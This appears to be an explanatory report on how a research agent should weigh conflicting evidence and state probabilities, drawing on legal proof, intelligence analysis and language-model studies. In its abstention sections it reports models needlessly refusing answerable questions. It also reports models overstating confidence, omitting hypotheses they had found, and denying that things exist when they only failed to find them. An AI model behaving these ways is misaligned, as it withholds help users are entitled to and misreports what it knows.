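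Wigmore's chart shows what a person believes about each link and how those beliefs lead to a conclusion. He did not expect it to determine what anyone should believe. A chart for an ordinary trial can contain hundreds of items, but an agent probably needs to chart only the two or three documents that the conclusion depends on.

### Jurors and stories

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors seem to fit the evidence into a story about what happened, with motives, actions and consequences, and then choose the verdict that best matches it. Jurors are more confident in a story that covers more of the evidence, holds together and has no good rival.

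In an experiment published in 1988, 130 students judged the same murder case with the evidence in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's was arranged by witness, 78% found the defendant guilty. When the arrangements were swapped, only 31% did. Since the evidence was the same, the difference in verdicts came from how easily the students could build a story from each side's evidence.

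Stories help people notice gaps, such as a missing motive, but they also give an advantage to anyone who can supply a neat story. A reader who judged explanations by how neatly their parts fit together might prefer D6's explanation, a switch to generators, over a messier one in which the operator is wrong and two workers are right.

### Proof as a choice between explanations

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that legal proof itself consists of comparing explanations, not just that jurors habitually compare them. Under their theory of relative plausibility, a civil court decides whose explanation of the evidence and events is more plausible, while criminal courts require more than that.

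One of Allen and Pardo's arguments concerns claims with several parts. Suppose a person suing a company has to prove that it was careless and that its carelessness caused an injury. If each part has a probability of 70% and the two are independent, each passes a threshold of 50%, but the probability that both are true is only 49%, so it is unclear whether the person should win. Allen and Pardo avoid this puzzle by comparing one whole account of the events with another. They also argue that the numbers a Bayesian calculation needs are usually unavailable, and that the result can change depending on which group of similar cases is used to estimate a frequency.

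Bayesians object that "plausible" needs a definition. If it means "probable", courts still need to calculate probabilities, and if it means something else, a court could choose an explanation that is less likely to be true. The best explanation can also be probably false. For example, if one explanation has a probability of 40% and two rivals have 30% each, the first is more probable than either rival but has a 60% chance of being wrong. Allen and Pardo answer that a party may offer several alternatives together, so the two rivals could be combined against the first. In practice, this brings their account quite close to adding up probabilities.

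Considering explanations helps the agent think of possibilities such as a partial shutdown or a switch to generators, which it would not get from a formula. Estimating probabilities is a better way to check whether the most satisfying explanation is also the most likely.

### Structured techniques as instructions for AI models

Nobody appears to have run a good test of whether ACH makes an AI system's conclusions more accurate. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest large experiment, which tested 15 models on 988 cases built from research papers, company accounts, reports on computer failures and accident investigations. The researchers removed the conclusions, and the models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

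Each model either answered a plain prompt directly or chose analytic skills from a library of 12, which included ACH, and applied them in sequence; every model was tested both ways. Another language model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings. Human experts also made 1,500 comparisons in three fields, and their ranking of the models was nearly the same as the language model's.

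The skills raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58, and its win rate fell from 71.8% with the plain prompt to 57.1% with the skills. The experiment did not score ACH separately, so it does not show whether ACH beat a plain prompt.

The effect of the skills varied by type of case. In finance, computer failures and accidents, where a model could submit several rival hypotheses, the skills added about 25 points on average and helped 11 of the 15 models. In the three scientific fields, where the models submitted a single hypothesis, the skills lowered scores by about 25 points and helped only three models. The Norvale question is more like an accident investigation, so this is mildly encouraging for structured techniques. But the judge rated the quality of the hypotheses, not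 whether the models could pick out the true one.

In the models' working notes, Zhong and colleagues found a possible reason for the losses. Some models produced several good explanations during the analysis, then left most of them out of the final answer. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, saw something similar when they gave GPT-4 ten documents about fictional terrorist plots. GPT-4 extracted more relevant facts when it worked through set steps than when it did the whole task at once (nine versus six), but it fully described fewer of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key (three versus six). The test used only one small set of documents and an old model. A simple precaution is to have the program, not the model, carry every hypothesis from the table into the final report, in line with Heuer's seventh step.

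### A shared table for analysts and models

Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026, *GroundWork*) built a system in which a person and a language model work on the same argument. The model extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and objections from documents. It can propose changes, but only the person can accept them. To compare rival claims, the system builds a table like Heuer's, with the evidence that best separates the claims at the top. The person can set aside an item of evidence and see how the judgement changes, which makes the sixth step of ACH much quicker.

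In a demonstration, an analyst used five public assessments to compare the hypotheses that the United States could and could not close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Much of the evidence described conditions that both sides accepted, such as dependence on China and limited domestic production, so it did not help decide between them. The analyst recorded what would settle the question, mainly how quickly new processing plants and magnet factories could expand. An ordinary summary could have listed the many signs of vulnerability and left the impression that they supported the pessimistic answer.

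The researchers wrote this scenario to show what the system can do. They also walked through it with four experts from consulting, product development, law and immunology, but none from intelligence. The experts recognised the structure from their own work, but said that whether evidence supports a claim is different from how much weight it deserves. The lawyer, for example, gives a Supreme Court ruling precedence over lower courts' rulings, however many there are. Vink and colleagues did not measure whether anyone reached better conclusions with the system.

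### Debate between agents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces another design, MADAM-RAG, in which a separate agent reads each document and answers the question from it alone. An aggregator model compares the answers and writes a summary with its reasons. The agents read the summary and may defend or revise their answers. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

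The system should keep several answers when a question is ambiguous and drop false ones. If asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, it should give one year for the basketball player and another for the professor of the same name, and reject a third year that comes from a false document.

Wang and colleagues compared this with putting all the documents into one prompt. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong ones. FaithEval tests resistance to false information, and AmbigDocs tests ambiguous questions. RAMDocs, which the researchers created, combines false information, ambiguous questions and irrelevant documents.

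| Model | Test | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | FaithEval | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| | AmbigDocs | 54.2% | 58.2% |
| | RAMDocs | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | FaithEval | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| | AmbigDocs | 41.2% | 52.7% |
| | RAMDocs | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | FaithEval | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| | AmbigDocs | 51.5% | 63.0% |
| | RAMDocs | 25.0% | 28.0% |

*Share of questions answered correctly*

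MADAM-RAG did better in every case, but the gains were smallest on RAMDocs, the most realistic of the three tests. It still got about two-thirds or more of the questions there wrong. Its accuracy also fell as the researchers added more false documents, though it stayed above that of the other methods. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may benefit less from MADAM-RAG.

Much of the benefit came from reading the documents separately, before any debate. With Llama on FaithEval, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.8% after one round with the aggregator, and later rounds added another 5.3 points. Removing the aggregator lowered accuracy by 19 points, so the model that compares the answers matters more than the exchange between the agents.

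In the Norvale case, this design would share two weaknesses of a simple vote. It would give each copy its own agent unless the system merged the copies first, and it would probably get no answer from the grid data. D6's agent, however, would have a complete explanation to defend. The design compares the answers in the documents, whereas ACH assesses how well each hypothesis accounts for all the evidence. A developer could combine the two methods by assigning an agent to each hypothesis instead of each document and giving every agent the same evidence.

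## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The agent puts the probability of a stoppage at Norvale at 84%. Whether that is enough depends on what the user plans to do. A journalist may want one sentence for a background note, while a customer of the plant may be about to cancel a contract. Courts similarly apply different standards of proof to different kinds of case.

### Three legal standards

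Some legal scholars, known as legal probabilists, read each standard as a probability that the claim must exceed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives typical figures for American courts:

| Standard | Typical use | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Most civil cases | 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weightier civil decisions, such as committing someone to hospital against their will | 75–80% |
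| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | About 90–95% |

The same accusation can meet one standard of proof but not another. In 1995 a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, but the victims' families later won a civil suit under the lower standard.

Judges rarely give jurors a numerical threshold for proof. One American appeal court warned that attempts to define reasonable doubt only "muddy the water". The legal scholar Laurence Tribe feared that formulas would make jurors feel they were performing a mechanical task and forget their humane role. The case for a numerical threshold is stronger for an AI agent, because it has no such role and a program needs some explicit rule. A threshold will still work poorly if the agent's probability estimates are inaccurate.

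### Where a threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of acting on it when it is false, and C2 the cost of holding back when it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

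Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision turns out than the right one would have in the same circumstances. If cancelling the Norvale contract by mistake loses 8 units and keeping it would have gained 2, C1 is 10.

A threshold of 0.91 does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. If every defendant had a 95% probability of guilt, a court using this threshold would convict them all. About 5% of the convictions would be wrong, and there would be no wrongful acquittals.

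For the journalist's note, the two errors are about equally bad, so a probability of 84% is enough to report that production probably stopped. Suppose that for the customer, cancelling by mistake is ten times as bad as failing to cancel after a real stoppage. The customer then needs a probability above 91% to cancel, so they should not cancel yet. A probability of 84% is equivalent to odds of 5.33 to 1, so it justifies acting if acting by mistake is less than 5.33 times as bad as failing to act when production has stopped.

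### Claims with several parts

The 84% covers both a full stop and a partial shutdown. If the customer cares only about a full stop, the relevant figure is 57.6%, which is the 84.2% probability of some stoppage multiplied by the 68.4% probability that a stoppage affected the whole plant. With a threshold of 60%, the claim of a full stop would fail even though both of those probabilities are above the threshold.

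In Allen and Pardo's example of the conjunction problem, two independent elements each have a probability of 0.7, so the probability that both are true is only 0.49. Common-law courts nevertheless seem to treat a case as proved once each element is proved.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggests comparing the claimant's full account with each alternative. Suppose both elements of a claim are true with probability 0.49, only the first with 0.21, only the second with 0.21, and neither with 0.09. The claimant's account is then more than twice as probable as any single alternative. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the defendant needs only one of the three alternatives to be true, and together they have a probability of 0.51. The statistician Philip Dawid suggests using likelihood ratios, instead of final probabilities, to measure how strongly the evidence supports the claim. But Urbaniak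 shows that the ratio for the combined claim can still be lower than the ratios for its parts.

Whatever courts should do, an agent minimising expected loss has to use the probability that all the claims its action depends on are true. This matters for long reports. If a recommendation depends on ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%.

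### The gatecrasher problem

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can tell who paid. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1%, which is just enough for a civil judgment. Yet it seems wrong to hold that person liable, and if the organisers sued everyone, they would win against 499 people who had paid.

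A higher threshold does not remove the difficulty. In a similar example, 99 of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard, and nobody knows which one did not. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one picked at random.

Some legal probabilists accept the verdicts that seem wrong. They point out that eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and that greater use of statistics should make courts more accurate overall. Most philosophers have instead tried to explain what the rodeo evidence lacks:

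- **Sensitivity.** The attendance figures would be the same whether or not this particular spectator had paid. A guard who says she saw the spectator climb the fence would probably not say so if he had paid.
- **Individualised evidence.** The figures describe a crowd, while the guard describes one person. Critics reply that the guard's word also depends on a general rate, namely how often such witnesses are right.
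- **Comparative explanation.** The figures fit the story that this spectator paid about as well as the story that he did not, so they give a court no reason to prefer either.

Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, proposes a related test in which proof must rule out every relevant way of being wrong. In the rodeo case, the possibility that the defendant is one of the 499 is relevant, and the evidence does nothing to rule it out.

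There is no agreed solution, but the replies give similar advice about base rates, which are the general frequencies an agent starts from. If the agent knew only that a strike had closed 84% of the chemical plants in Norvale's region on 3 March, it would again put the probability of a stoppage at Norvale at 84%. Someone placing a bet could treat the two situations alike. But if the agent reported that Norvale had stopped, it would in effect accuse the operator of a false denial because of what happened at other plants. The agent should write that most plants in the region stopped and that it found no evidence about Norvale itself.

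In the actual case, evidence about the plant multiplied the prior odds by 2/3 × 4 × 8, or about 21. An agent can report this figure alongside the probability. It could also require the figure to reach a minimum before making a damaging claim about a named person or company.

### How complete the evidence is

An agent that has read nothing about a dispute and an agent that has read twenty evenly divided studies might both give a claim a 50% probability. The second has much more evidence, so one more study should change its estimate less. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight.

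The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that courts should also ask whether the evidence is reasonably complete, meaning that it includes what a conscientious investigation would have produced. Others would lower the probability when there is suspiciously little evidence. That makes sense if a party may be hiding something. In other cases, a reader who sees 60% can't tell whether the evidence is mixed or mostly missing. Checking for completeness does not solve the rodeo case either, since no further evidence exists there.

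The 84% for Norvale is fairly fragile, since proof of the switch to generators would lower it to 40%. The agent has not yet looked for shipping records or an old permit that lists generators. So it should keep a list of the evidence it would expect to exist, marking each item as found, looked for but not found, or not yet looked for.

### When another search is worth its cost

Another search is useful only if it could change the decision. In the customer example, if missing a stoppage means a loss of 1 unit and cancelling by mistake means a loss of 10, keeping the contract now has an expected loss of 0.84 units.

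Suppose the agent can obtain shipping records. Assume deliveries would stop in 80% of cases where production stopped and 10% of cases where it continued, and that the records are independent of the other evidence.

| Records show that deliveries | Chance of this result | Probability of a stoppage afterwards | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceased | 69% | 98% | Cancel |
| Continued | 31% | 54% | Keep the contract |

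The customer would cancel by mistake if production continued but deliveries stopped, which has a probability of 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016 and an expected cost of 0.16. The customer would miss a stoppage if production stopped but deliveries continued, which has a probability of 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.17 and an expected cost of 0.17. The total expected cost is 0.33, so the records are worth 0.84 − 0.33, or about 0.52 units using unrounded figures, and the agent should get them if they cost less than that.

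The same records would not change the journalist's conclusion. Even if they showed that deliveries had continued, the probability of a stoppage would be 54%, and "probably stopped" would still be the better report. They would only change how confident the journalist should sound.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, turn this reasoning into a rule for working through a ranked list. Keep reading if

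chance that the next document has useful evidence × value of perfect information > cost of reading it

The value of perfect information is how much the user would gain on average from learning the truth before deciding. For the customer, it is 0.84 units, because someone who knew the truth would make no mistakes. No document can be worth more than this. With a 30% chance of finding the shipping records, the rule would allow a cost of up to 0.25 units, while the records justify only 0.15. The rule therefore allows somewhat too much searching when documents are imperfect evidence.

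Fletcher and Stevenson tested it on searches for earlier inventions that would invalidate a patent application. In the setting that demanded the strongest evidence, their simplest version read an average of 3.4 documents and reached the right decision in 89.1% of cases. A method that aimed to find a fixed share of all relevant documents was right every time, but read 2,148 documents. At the price the researchers set for reading, the extra reading cost far more than the added accuracy was worth. Someone facing a ruinous lawsuit might set different costs and choose to read more.

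In medical reviews, where each study shifts the answer only slightly, judging several documents as a batch often worked better. One study may not be worth reading on its own even though ten together would be. A fixed limit on the amount of reading worked best when the reviewers were willing to act on weak evidence.

### A default for unsettled questions

If the agent runs out of worthwhile searches before it reaches the threshold, the burden of proof determines the default conclusion. In a civil court, a claimant whose case is judged exactly 50% likely to be true loses, because the claimant normally has the burden.

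An agent's default should depend on which error is worse. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the burden of proof is on the claim that they are safe, and the default advice is not to combine them without asking a pharmacist. For the Norvale customer, the default is to keep the contract. The agent should choose the default before it searches, so that it can't pick whichever one suits the pages it finds.

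Balanced evidence leaves the probability where it started, which need not be 50%. If the probability of a stoppage starts at 20%, and one report favours a stoppage with a likelihood ratio of 4 while another opposes it with a ratio of 1/4, the reports cancel out and the probability returns to 20%. A default is most useful when nobody can defend a starting probability.

A default is also different from a finding. If the Norvale evidence had been too weak, the right report would have been "I could not establish whether production stopped" rather than "production continued".

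### Whether models apply a stated threshold

Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining (declining to answer), so a guess can only help the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in the test instructions to show when guessing makes sense.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold, though a developer who saw only the 91% might have concluded that they were being careful.

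Larger models also respond weakly to the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong one. The best threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is the formula above with C2 set to 1. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100.

The researchers then applied the threshold from outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on these questions, which was too inflated for any threshold to make up for.

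Correcting the confidence first helps, but the correction may not transfer. When Moon adjusted it on one set of questions and applied it to another, the outside threshold did worse at 75% than simply offering the words "I abstain". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers some evidence that models' confidence does influence when they abstain. Models seem to have a useful confidence signal, but they apply it too loosely for a developer to rely on the prompt alone.

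When evidence conflicts, a model can also have plenty of material that is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the retrieved passages were insufficient. The instruction made the models check whether they had an answer, but not whether it was true. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage had a false name or figure in place of the right answer, and 63% of those answers repeated the falsehood.

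### When agents stop searching

More searching can make an agent less likely to abstain when a question can't be answered. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. With o4-mini, accuracy levelled off after about seven searches while abstention kept getting worse. One likely reason is that people write about what they know, so few pages state that something is unknown.

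*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features of the video game Minecraft, some of which were too new for the models or the document collection to cover. A single round of retrieval increased correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting models request up to two more rounds then reduced it in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%).

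Some models denied that the new features existed. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item. The Norvale agent would make the same mistake if it wrote that the engineering institute behind D6 does not exist, when it has only failed to find any trace of it.

Agents may also keep using a source they have judged useless. In the experiments in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a search tool returned irrelevant paragraphs. The models whose judgements the researchers recorded called these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five consecutive useless results, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when forced to answer at that point.

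Writing the rule "answer after five useless results" into the prompt had only a partial effect. When the surrounding program enforced the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate across working and failing tools rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The agents answered partly from memory, which is unsuitable for a report that needs citations. After a run of useless results, a research agent should instead change its source or fall back on its default.

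The opposite error is to stop too soon. In *Synthetic Web*, GPT-5 hardly searched more when a planted article contradicted the others. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses one test for both errors. The system lists the claims an answer needs and stops searching once the retrieved text supports all of them. With ideal lists, this cut search rounds by 20–45% for a small agent that tended to search too long, with little change in accuracy. The reduction was smaller when a model had to write the list from the question alone.

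A larger agent often stopped before it had support for every claim. On 511 questions from one test set where this happened, making it continue raised the share of correct answers from 16.2% to 32.3%.

This test checks only for support, so a planted page could satisfy it even if the page is false. For disputed claims, the list should also include a search for evidence against the answer. The Norvale agent's list would cover whether production stopped, whether the whole plant was affected, and whether anything besides D6 points to generators.

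### The cost of abstaining too often

A system that never answers makes no false statements, but it is useless. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that measures wrong answers and needless abstentions on one scale. With a threshold of τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is therefore *p* − τ. The Norvale agent would lose more expected points by refusing to tell the journalist anything (0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34) than by telling the customer to cancel (0.91 − 0.84 = 0.07).

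Models sometimes abstain when they should answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking abstained on 12% of questions even though it had enough information, and some smaller models did so more often. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions under a threshold of only 10%. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that irrelevant pages also led models to refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

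Safeguards against false evidence can make this worse. Setiawan tried a check that compares the answer from the documents with the model's answer from memory and abstains if they differ. It reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered, from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also rejected many correct answers. A check like this penalises retrieval when it is most useful, because the documents contain information the model lacks.

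Prompts can encourage abstention with a smaller loss of accuracy. When Xie and colleagues showed six models a few examples of good abstention, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 63.4% on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. If a correct abstention counts as much as a correct answer, the 13.2-point gain outweighs the 1.8-point loss when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable.

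Training may reduce the conflict between the two aims. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes models trained to assess each document and then how the documents relate before answering. Their F1 score for refusing at the right times was at least 0.826, while untrained models scored at most 0.429. Both missed and needless refusals lower this score.

An agent can also give a partial answer instead of a full one or none. It can tell the customer that production probably stopped, advise against cancelling yet, and explain that the shipping records could change that advice.

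## Stating likelihood and confidence

Once the agent has a probability, it has to put it into words. If it tells the journalist that production "probably" stopped, the journalist may infer a different probability from the one the agent meant, because people, including those who write such words, disagree widely about what they mean.

### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official then asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had prepared the estimate, had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures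 ranged from 20% to 80%.

A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. American military chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five grades between certainty and impossibility. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and allowed no modifiers with it, which ruled out phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues objected that the chart gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on making the chart binding, and conceded that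 many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the words.

### The scale in ICD 203

ICD 203 does impose a vocabulary. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
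| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set of likelihood terms, and a product that mixes sets must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. The word for a given probability also depends on which scale the writer uses. For example, 84% is "very likely" under ICD 203, "probable" on Kent's chart and "likely" in NATO's doctrine, where "likely" covers 60% to 90%.

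The directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two candidates might also give each an even chance of winning an election, but with low confidence.

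A product that states a confidence level must not combine it with a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers of "We have moderate confidence that an attack is very likely" may merge the two into a single, vaguer probability. Two sentences are clearer: "An attack is very likely. Our confidence in this judgement is moderate because it rests on one source."

Confidence levels are also hard to combine. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) looked at cyberattack warnings in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*. They found no clear answer to whether two reports of "middle" confidence should make the recipient more or less worried.

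An agent that passes a conclusion to another agent should also pass on its starting odds, because the same conclusion can come from evidence for or against a claim. Suppose two people with independent evidence each conclude that a threat has a 50% chance of being real. If both started at 20% (odds of 1/4), each person's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, and combining it gives odds of 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 80%. If both started at 80% (odds of 4), each person's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and combining it gives odds of 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4, or 20%.

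### The answer for Norvale

The three ways of handling the Norvale documents lead to three different words:

| Treatment of the documents | Probability of a stoppage | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| Copies merged, D6 given no weight | 84% | Very likely |
| D3 and D4 counted as separate reports | 98.8% | Almost certain |
| D6 accepted as a real engineering report | 35% | Unlikely |

A reader who sees only the word can't tell that it resulted from an error in handling the sources. The customer who needs more than 91% to cancel the contract would cancel on the second answer but not on the first or third.

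ICD 203 also asks analysts to give the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change it. An answer that follows these rules might read:

> It is very likely (about 84%) that the Norvale plant stopped at least part of its production on 3 March. A full stop is likely (about 58%). The main evidence is a regional newspaper's report quoting two unnamed workers, and grid data showing a 70% fall in the site's power draw. Two news sites repeat the newspaper's story without adding to it. The operator denies that production stopped. My confidence in this judgement is low because I have not ruled out that the plant switched to its own generators, which could also explain the fall in power. The only source for a switch is a web page from an institute I could not trace, so I gave the page no weight. Proof of a switch would lower the probability of a stoppage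 to about 40%. The probability would rise to about 98% if shipping records showed that deliveries ceased, and fall to about 54% if they showed that deliveries continued.

"Very likely" and "low confidence" are compatible here because the evidence so far points fairly strongly to a stoppage, but one further document could reverse the conclusion. ICD 203 does not define the confidence levels, so another analyst might call this moderate confidence. The reason is therefore more useful than the label. The agent uses "possible" in Kent's sense because it has no good basis for estimating the odds of a switch.

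### How readers interpret the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what the term meant, the average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

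The problem also occurs in other languages. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of those who saw only the words understood them as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw the numbers in brackets.

Readers tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, according to research summarized in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. A reader of the Norvale answer might therefore take "very likely" to mean only slightly more likely than not.

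Context probably also affects how people interpret words for probability. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, reports that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, though their answers varied widely. People agree more about what these words mean when they see them alone than in a sentence about climate or politics, where their own views may affect how they read them.

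A glossary is a weak remedy because people often ignore such guidelines, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities*. Putting the number in the sentence works better. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people and found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. According to the preprint, combining the two was no better than using numbers alone. The Norvale answer therefore needs its percentages but could omit the words.

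### Two measures of calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If a well-calibrated agent assigns a probability of 84% to each of a hundred claims, about 84 of them should be true. The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) compare stated probabilities with outcomes, and lower is better for both.

The Brier score is the average of

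(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. To calculate ECE, one sorts the claims into groups with similar stated probabilities and averages the following gap, weighting each group by its size:

|share of claims that were true − average stated probability|

Suppose six of ten claims are true, and three systems assess them:

| Stated probabilities | Brier score | ECE |
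|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 60% for every claim | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% for the six true claims, 10% for the four false ones | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The second system has a perfect ECE because 60% of its claims are true, but its confidence does not distinguish true claims from false ones. The third system's confidence separates them perfectly but is slightly too low overall. A developer who looked only at ECE would choose the second system. The third has the better Brier score, which measures both calibration and how well a system separates true claims from false ones.

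A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a method is. If Norvale did stop, the double-counted estimate of 98.8% scores 0.0001, which is nearly perfect, while the careful estimate of 84% scores 0.03. But over many cases where 84% was the correct probability, stating 84% would score best, averaging about 0.13, compared with about 0.16 for 98.8% and 0.37 for 35%.

### How well calibrated analysts are

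Intelligence analysts can be very accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit from 2005 to 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, whereas someone who always gave the overall rate at which the events occurred would have scored 0.240.

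The analysts were underconfident, especially about harder and more important questions. A correction that changed 75% to 90% and 90% to certainty, with similar changes at the low end, cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasts. They left out numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, about a fifth of the total, but including these with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts originally expressed in words and found very good calibration and, again, underconfidence.

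A larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found the opposite bias among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

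The two results are compatible. Friedman's participants gave quick answers to 30 or 40 survey questions, while the Canadian forecasts came from internal versions of intelligence reports. Managers reviewed those forecasts, and the analysts normally consulted other experts while drafting. The questions and professions also differed. Some of the Canadian analysts' advantage may come from having to defend their forecasts, as Mandel and Barnes suggest.

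Spending about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence helped Friedman's officials. Those who did this first scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). They would still have done better by always answering 50%.

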